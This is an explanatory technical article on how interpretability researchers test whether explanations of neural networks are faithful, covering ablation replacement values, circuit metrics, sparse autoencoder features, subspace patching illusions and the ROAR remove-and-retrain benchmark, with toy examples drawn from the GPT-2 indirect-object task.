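# Counterfactual regeneration as evidence that an explanation is faithful

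## The remove-and-regenerate test and what it is meant to show

An explanation of a neural network's behaviour is a claim about what caused that behaviour. The supposed cause may be a word in the input, a component inside the network, a step in the reasoning that a language model wrote before its answer, or a piece of knowledge stored during training. Researchers commonly test such a claim by removing the supposed cause, running the model again and checking whether its behaviour changes. For example, if an explanation attributes a model's rejection of a loan application to the applicant's postcode, researchers can delete the postcode and see whether the model still rejects the application.

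"Counterfactual regeneration" is a label here for the whole family of such tests, not an established term. The nearest phrase in use is probably "counterfactual generation", which *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses for writing altered inputs for a test of this kind. The plainer name "remove-and-regenerate test" covers what researchers call erasure, ablation, knockout or unlearning, depending on their field.

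### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while a plausible explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing prose about a model's decision, but that training does nothing to ensure the prose reflects how the model decided. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason that the model never used.

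A removal test uses the model's behaviour as evidence of whether an explanation is faithful, so it does not depend on readers' judgment or on whether the explanation helps them. Readers who could recognise a faithful explanation by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights do not show how the model works.

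A good explanation mentions everything that mattered and leaves out what made no difference. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation repeating the entire input word for word will never omit a relevant word, but it is useless.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) similarly contrast "faithful simplifications" with "just-so" stories that have no connection to the model's internal workings.

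### The test in four steps

1. An explanation names something, X, and says that X produced the behaviour.
2. The experimenter removes X.
3. The model produces its behaviour again without X.
4. The experimenter compares the two behaviours.

The comparison needs a number. Let $f$ be a score for the behaviour, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $M$ be the intact model and $M_{-X}$ the model without X (or, where X is part of the input, the same model running on the edited input). The effect of X is the average behaviour of the intact model minus the average behaviour without X:

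$$\Delta(X) = \mathbb{E}_x[f(M, x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[f(M_{-X}, x)]$$

where both averages run over the same inputs $x$. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use this form with accuracy as the score, so a model that falls from 90% correct to 60% shows an effect of 30 percentage points. An average can conceal a good deal. If removing X raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, $\Delta(X)$ is zero even though X mattered every time.

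*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea behind the formula to David Hume and David Lewis. Lewis held that an event E causally depends on C if E occurs given C and would not have occurred without C. He also observed that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, which is the source of most of the trouble with null results.

An experimenter can remove material in several places. Deleting words from the input is the usual way to check an attribution method, which scores each input feature by its supposed importance to a prediction. Deleting the top-scoring words should change the prediction, while deleting the lowest-scoring words should not. An experimenter can also overwrite activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input, or target the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.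 For the chain of thought, Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation reflects how the model decided from whether the answer causally depends on the written text. The second question makes sense only if the model writes the text before the answer.

The remaining place is the weights, which training fixes and which stay the same from one input to the next. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), editing weights is not equivalent to overwriting activations. How well a part's activations can bring about a behaviour and how much the model loses when that part is removed from its weights depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

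The simplest way to regenerate the behaviour is to remove X and run the same model again on the same input, recomputing everything else. If the model samples its text at random, two runs can differ even with X in place, so the experimenter has to sample many times and compare the difference with ordinary variation. The experimenter can also retrain the model without X, but the retrained model will have different weights and may have learned to do the same job by other means.

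### A running example and the parts of a language model

The natural next word in the unfinished sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, carries out this task, called indirect object identification. The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. It suits removal tests because the right answer is a single word, there is one obvious wrong answer, and an experimenter can freely vary the names, places and objects.

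GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. None of these parts overwrites what came before. Each reads the running vector at a position, known as the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering layer $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer, then after the heads have done their work the stream is

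$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

The logit margin is the raw score for the correct token minus the raw score for a competing token, here "Mary" minus "John". Since the logits come from a sum, each component adds its own share to the margin, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. It adds 1 to the margin in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting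 probability.

The margin is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next. One weakness is that general damage that flattens all the scores will shrink the margin, even if the damage is unrelated to how the model chooses between names.

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The prompts were not identical, but the gap may largely reflect a stricter score that requires the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name. So the size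 of an effect, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the choice of $f$.

A circuit is a set of internal components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the sentence about Mary and John.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the part is removed. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything except the part is removed or scrambled. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for sufficiency by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average value. The margin changed by 0.46, or 13%, so the 26 heads on their own came within 13% of the full model. (They call this result "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A circuit could match the model's score and still leave out parts that the model uses.)

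Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, so each is necessary, but neither can produce the output alone. If either one is enough to produce the output, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An experimenter who only removes components, one at a time, will find both in the first case and neither in the second.

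Researchers do not always observe this difference in their published claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Roughly half were worded so that a reader could take them as stronger than the evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. A typical mistake is to call a component "the" mechanism because changing it changes the output, when other mechanisms may produce the same output.

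### Two toy cases

Suppose a system has two parts with values $a$ and $b$, and its output is $y = \max(a, b)$. On some input both parts equal 1, so $y = 1$. Removing $a$ by setting it to 0 gives $y = \max(0, 1) = 1$, so the measured effect is zero. Removing $b$ alone gives the same result, but removing both gives $y = 0$. Anyone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that nothing in the system produces the output. An unchanged output after removing $a$ therefore does not show that $a$ contributes nothing.

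*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) includes a small network in which two inputs both equal 1 and setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

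Averaging over more inputs only partly helps. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 on a random half of the inputs, independently, and 0 otherwise. The intact system's output then averages 3/4. Without $a$ it averages 1/2, so the effect of $a$ is 1/4, and so is the effect of $b$. Removing both has an effect of 3/4, which is more than the sum of the two single effects. Tests that erase input words one by one usually assume that the words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it, and it fails in this example. Testing combinations would help, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

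It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. More often, several parts each contribute measurably to an effect. Removing one part at a time will then reveal these contributions, though it may understate their size.

The second case shows the opposite error. Let $b$ hold the answer, $+1$ for "Mary" and $-1$ for "John", and let $a$ vary at random between 4 and 6, independently of the names. The system outputs $b$ whenever $a$ is at least 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. On every input so far, $a$ has been well above 1 and the output has been right. An experimenter then removes $a$ by setting it to 0, a value it never normally takes. The output becomes 0 on every sentence and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, the largest effect the test can register, although $a$ carried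 no information about the answer. Replacing $a$ with its value from another sentence would not have changed the output. A result of "change" therefore does not show that the system used the information in $a$.

$a$ did matter, since the output depends on its staying above 1. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) relies on roughly this point in arguing that a head whose removal degrades performance must have been contributing causally. But an explanation is usually a stronger claim, such as that the model got "Mary" from this head, and the toy system did not get its output from $a$ in that sense. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They hold that an intervention supports the claim that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but does not by itself identify the mechanism. The worry also applies to real networks.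 Wang and colleagues avoided zero as a replacement value partly because later parts of a network may depend on an earlier part's average output as a fixed offset.

The test can therefore mislead in three ways. Redundancy can hide a real cause, because another part is already enough to support the behaviour when the first is removed. Compensation can hide one even if no spare was active beforehand, because the remaining parts change what they contribute after the removal. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this makes a part's importance depend on what else is still available. Off-distribution values, meaning inputs or activations unlike those that occur on ordinary data, can produce a large effect even if the removed part held nothing relevant.

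## Ablating components and features inside a model

Every ablation has to replace a component's output with some other value, because other parts of the network take that output as input. The result depends on the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the usual choices. Let $A(x)$ be the output of component $A$ on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter replaces $A(x)$ with $a$ and runs the rest of the model as usual.

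### Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation

Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros:

$$M_A(x, 0)$$

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to test whether the model relies on anything in that output, including a part that is the same on every input. It needs no data, but zero has no special meaning for most components. An attention head may never output anything near zero, and training has fitted the later layers to the outputs the head does produce.

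Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset of inputs $X'$:

$$M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X'}[A(X')])$$

Replacing a component's output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part of the output, so it tests whether the model relies on how the output varies between inputs. The information removed depends on the dataset. If every sentence has the same form as the one about Mary and John, the average keeps whatever signals that a name comes next and loses only the information about which name. The average may also be a value that the component never takes.

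Resampling ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, drawn at random from the dataset:

$$M_A(x, A(X'))$$

Replacing a component's value with its value on another input tests whether the model relies on the value that belongs to this particular input. The component really does produce each substituted value, but that value may conflict with everything else the model has computed about $x$. Li and Janson call this kind of damage "spoofing". Unlike deletion, which removes information about $x$, spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats $x$ as a different input or receives a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. For example, if the substituted value comes from a sentence about Alice, a head that identifies the right name may now promote "Alice", which is worse than promoting no name.

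Counterfactual ablation, a common refinement, takes the replacement from an input that matches $x$ except in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with different names. This reduces the clash, but someone has to construct the matched inputs for each task, and a replacement that depends on $x$ may still carry useful information about $x$.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, substitutes the constant that does the least harm:

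$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\,[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]$$

where $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The proof that no input-independent replacement does less damage is short. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the constant $a$. A method that draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss equal to the average of $g$ over the values drawn, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.

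Optimal ablation tests whether the model could do without a component's information if the most favourable constant replaced it. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. All four methods remove everything the component could convey about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage in a typical ablation experiment comes from the replacement value.

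A weakness of this method is that gradient descent fits $a^*$ to the task without restricting it to values the component actually takes. The fitted constant may change the input to later layers in a way that happens to help on every sentence in the dataset. A small loss then shows that the model can do the task with a well-chosen constant in place of the component, but not that it normally ignores the component.

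### A worked case

We can extend the earlier toy system, in which one part only had to stay above a threshold, to compare all four methods. Suppose a unit outputs 3, 4 or 5 at random, regardless of the names in the sentence. A later unit produces a logit margin of 3 in favour of the right name if it receives at least 2 from the first unit, and a margin of 0 otherwise.

Zero ablation sends 0 to the later unit, which reduces the margin from 3 to 0 even though the first unit carries no information about the names. Mean ablation sends 4 and resampling sends 3, 4 or 5, and both leave the margin at 3. Optimal ablation can choose any constant of 2 or more.

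Mean ablation can mislead in the same way as zero ablation. Suppose the unit outputs $-4$ or $4$ with equal probability, and the later unit works whenever it receives a number of magnitude 2 or more. The mean is 0, which the unit never outputs, so mean ablation stops the later unit from working and destroys the margin. Resampling still leaves the margin intact because it always supplies $-4$ or $4$.

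Resampling has a different problem when the unit carries the answer. Let the unit's output $b$ be $+1$ for "Mary" and $-1$ for "John", equally often, and let the model output $3b$. The mean of $b$ is 0, so replacing $b$ with its mean gives an output of 0 and a squared error of 9 on every sentence. Resampling gives the right value half the time, with no error, and the opposite value half the time, with a squared error of $6^2 = 36$, so its average squared error is 18. Both methods delete all the information in $b$, but the measured damage is twice as large with resampling. If the experimenter scores the average margin instead, the two methods agree, since both reduce it from 3 to 0.

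### How far a circuit's score depends on the method

The same choices affect sufficiency tests of whole circuits, such as Wang, Variengien and colleagues' test, in which 26 heads kept 87% of the logit margin under mean ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered the score. Ablating single connections between components raised it. When they ablated connections at specific positions, which they considered closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly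 than the full model did. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. If the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 87.5% and 500%, gives 294%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but misdescribe it on many individual sentences.

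Some of this variation comes from asking different questions rather than from noise. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network, compiled from a program instead of trained, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. An earlier benchmark had marked down circuit-finding algorithms for missing such connections, because its answer key assumed zero ablation while the algorithms used resampling. With an answer key that matched the ablation method, and with two of the three algorithms adapted to work on connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

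Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each ablation method for the Mary-and-John task. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% below that with counterfactual ablation, 62% below that with mean ablation and 88% below that with resampling. Earlier tests may therefore have understated how much of the behaviour a small circuit explains because they used poor replacement values, although the fitted constants outside the circuit could be producing some of that behaviour.

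### Ablating sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron or head often takes part in several unrelated jobs, so researchers also ablate finer units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a plural noun. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

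$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is now the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

To ablate feature $i$, the experimenter sets $f_i$ to zero, to its mean or to its value on another input. Zero is a more natural choice for a feature than for a head, because any one feature is inactive on most inputs. If the experimenter feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, the activation loses $f_i v_i + \epsilon$, and the measured effect includes the autoencoder's error. Subtracting only $f_i v_i$ from the original activation avoids this. Marks and colleagues kept the error terms as separate nodes in their circuits for the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. When they removed the error terms in the residual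 stream, performance collapsed, so those terms contain a good deal of information that the models use. An unchanged output after ablating a feature is therefore also inconclusive, because the error term may still contain some of the same information.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used feature ablation to study chains of thought. They ran five open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on four sets of questions in reasoning, science and arithmetic. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and the analysis covered only questions on which the two answers agreed. A single autoencoder decomposed the activation at the answer position in both runs. The experimenters then subtracted the features active in both runs from the direct run, leaving the error term in place, and measured the drop in the probability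 of the answer:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the original activation and $r'$ is the activation without the shared features.

The shared features made up between 33% and 75% of the active ones, so ablating them is a large edit that might lower the probability regardless of which features it removed. The experimenters therefore ablated equally many random features active in only one of the runs, then random features active only in the direct run, and then direct-run features chosen so that the total change to the activation was the same size. In all three cases $\Delta p$ was close to zero, while ablating the shared features caused a large drop. Ablating direct-only features along with the shared ones made almost no further difference. Ablating the same number of the strongest features in the direct run lowered the probability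 slightly more than ablating the shared features did.

These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. The result also held when the experimenters changed the autoencoder's size and sparsity (the correlation between settings was above 0.8). The ablation was worth doing because overlap between the two runs is, on its own, weak evidence of causal effect. Questions with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than the baseline to have an above-median $\Delta p$.

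The result's implications for the written reasoning are less clear. The direct answer depends on features that are also active after the model has reasoned in text, but this doesn't show that the text produced the second answer or that it mentions what mattered. In their case studies, the experimenters found influential shared features that the reasoning never mentioned. They interpret $\Delta p$ as a measure of how faithful the chain of thought is, but it is better evidence about the two internal states at the moment of answering.

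### Patching one direction and the dormant pathway

An experimenter can also overwrite one direction in an activation without using an autoencoder. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

$$\mathbf{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

and leaves everything at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ alone. If the model then behaves as though it had read A, the natural conclusion is that $\mathbf{v}$ carries the difference between the two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

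Their example is a network with three hidden units. On input $x$ the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $\mathbf{v} = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and the hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5. The patch produced this output by using the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, while the third unit still held 1.

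Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John task, some heads write information about the order of the names to the residual stream and later heads read it. Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP block between these heads for a direction that carries the order. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. Patching the resulting direction removed 46.7% of the logit margin in favor of the right answer, while patching the whole MLP layer increased that margin by 8%. The MLP's output weights compress 3,072 numbers into 768 and so discard at least 2,304 dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that those weights discard, its effect fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

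In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed both the label and the evidence. They applied the stripping check to the third unit of the toy network, which actually determines the output. The part left after stripping is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect. The check appears to reject a correct explanation. They argued more generally that real activations vary in directions that the next layer discards, so a correct direction will often have a discarded part.

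The 20% score depends on leaving the stripped vector shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, here $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The hidden states for inputs 5 and 1 differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, so the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. But the suspect direction leaves the same vector after stripping and also scores 100%, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues noted that if the network's hidden layer is described with different axes, the suspect direction takes over the role of the faithful one. They replied that in a real model such a change of axes would have to mix activations from different components.

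Wu and colleagues objected to how the GPT-2 result was measured. The patch on the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the margin, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the margin as a measure because several components jointly determine the answer, so three that each had this effect would together flip it. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. This criticism seems right, because a direction fitted to one pair may only force one answer.

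The reply does not explain why one direction in the MLP has a large effect when the whole MLP has almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a general account of such gaps. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 percentage points. Learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

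Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards a direction for changing the output as much as possible. When they trained the search to match the effect of swapping the entire input instead, most of the excess disappeared. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. An excess alone doesn't prove that a direction is spurious either, since Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also exceeds its whole-state figure (140.7% against 123.6%). A direction with no excess may still be spurious, as in the toy network, where the suspect direction and the whole hidden state both give an output of 5.

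### When off-distribution activations matter

The dormant unit in the toy network took the value 2, which no input produces. Replacing part of an activation with a real value from another input can easily create a combination that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. They proved that some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces. All three moved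 activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it matters when it switches on computation that ordinary inputs never use. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, units 1 and 2 detect class A, and unit 3 is silent on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation gives a score of 0.5, all of it from unit 3, which is enough for the network to output class A. The intervention changes the output as intended, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

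Distance from ordinary activations is a poor warning sign that an intervention gave the right answer through the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which of their 1,405,500 interventions depended on them. They checked whether interventions that gave the expected answer lay further from natural activations when they used a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", a nearest-neighbour distance separated the two groups with a score of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interventions that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations.

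Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This separated the groups with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, scores on the three larger models fell to 0.39 to 0.70.

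It is unclear how often unmodified models behave like this. By the same check, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on out-of-range activity. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in one setting, a grammar task in which Liu and Chen did not let the search use the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The low figures are reassuring about ordinary patching in the smaller models, but they do not rule out abnormal combinations, which the check often misses.

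### What each replacement value supports

| Replacement | If the behaviour changes | If the behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model relies on the component's output, perhaps only on its constant level | The model can do without both the constant and the varying part |
| Mean | The model relies on how the output varies, or cannot use the average value | The model can do without the variation, though it may need the constant |
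| Resampled | The value for this input matters, or a value from another input misleads the model | The model can do without the information specific to this input |
| Optimal constant | No constant will do, so the model relies on the variation | Some constant will do, though the model may normally use the variation |
| One patched direction | Changing this direction can steer the model | This change did not steer the model, though the direction may matter elsewhere |

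Every entry in the right-hand column assumes that no other component has taken over the job.

Two ablation methods together can rule out more explanations than either alone. If zero ablation of a head breaks the Mary-and-John task but mean ablation over sentences of the same form does not, later parts of the model depend on the head's average output, and the explanation that the head determines which name the model outputs is wrong. If resampling the head's output breaks the task but replacing it with an optimal constant does not, the head's output can cause errors, but the model can do the task without it. The explanation that the head is the source of "Mary" therefore requires that the task also fail under the optimal constant.

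## Removing input features and retraining the model

Researchers can test an attribution method by deleting the pixels or words it scores highest and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. This test has the same problem as off-distribution activations. A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, or a sentence without its adjectives, is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall even if the deleted parts did not matter.

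Unfamiliar inputs alone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, an image classifier that correctly labels 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new copy of the network on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

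### How unfamiliar inputs affect explanations

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, shared the worry about unfamiliar inputs but thought the usual argument for it was too weak. If someone replaces features in the input to a single trained model and its confidence falls, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

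Their own argument is that people who hear that the word "great" was important to a prediction expect this to reflect what the model learned about "great" from its data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the tendencies that designers build into a model and the random seed that sets its starting weights, so an explanation computed from such outputs partly describes the effects of the seed.

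They illustrate this with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a placeholder token, MASK, so the importance of the word is

$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{MASK})$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. MASK never appears in the training data, so nothing in the data determines $f(\text{MASK})$. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a confidence of 0.95, but one gives MASK 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The importance of "great" is 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

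Hase and colleagues proposed adding, for every training text, a copy with the same label and most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the explanations' scores, since removing the words that the same search procedure found important lowered the models' confidence by up to 24 points less. Hase and colleagues attribute the earlier, better-looking scores to how easy it is to find some deletion that pushes the confidence of a model trained only on complete texts to 0 or 1. Training on incomplete texts may also teach a model to rely less on any one word, so the difference may not be entirely an artefact. The method also has to be applied during training, so it can't be used to explain a model already in use.

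### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), leaves the original model alone and trains new ones.

1. Train a model, and have the attribution method score every pixel of every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring $k$ per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
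4. Repeat for several values of $k$, with five training runs each.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, and compare.

An attribution method $e$ beats a random guess at level $k$ if

$$\text{Acc}_k(\text{random}) - \text{Acc}_k(e) > 0$$

that is, if removing its favourite pixels hurts the new model more than removing random ones.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four depend on the label:

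$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and the entries of $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are random numbers drawn separately for each example, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed vectors, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that don't depend on the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the four informative ones were left to remove.

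On ImageNet, several popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. The plain gradient scores a pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while computing the gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares and VarGrad takes the variance. Averaging the 15 gradients without squaring them, as the original SmoothGrad does, did not produce this improvement. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy in per cent, and its last column comes from a companion test in which Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-scoring pixels.

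| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
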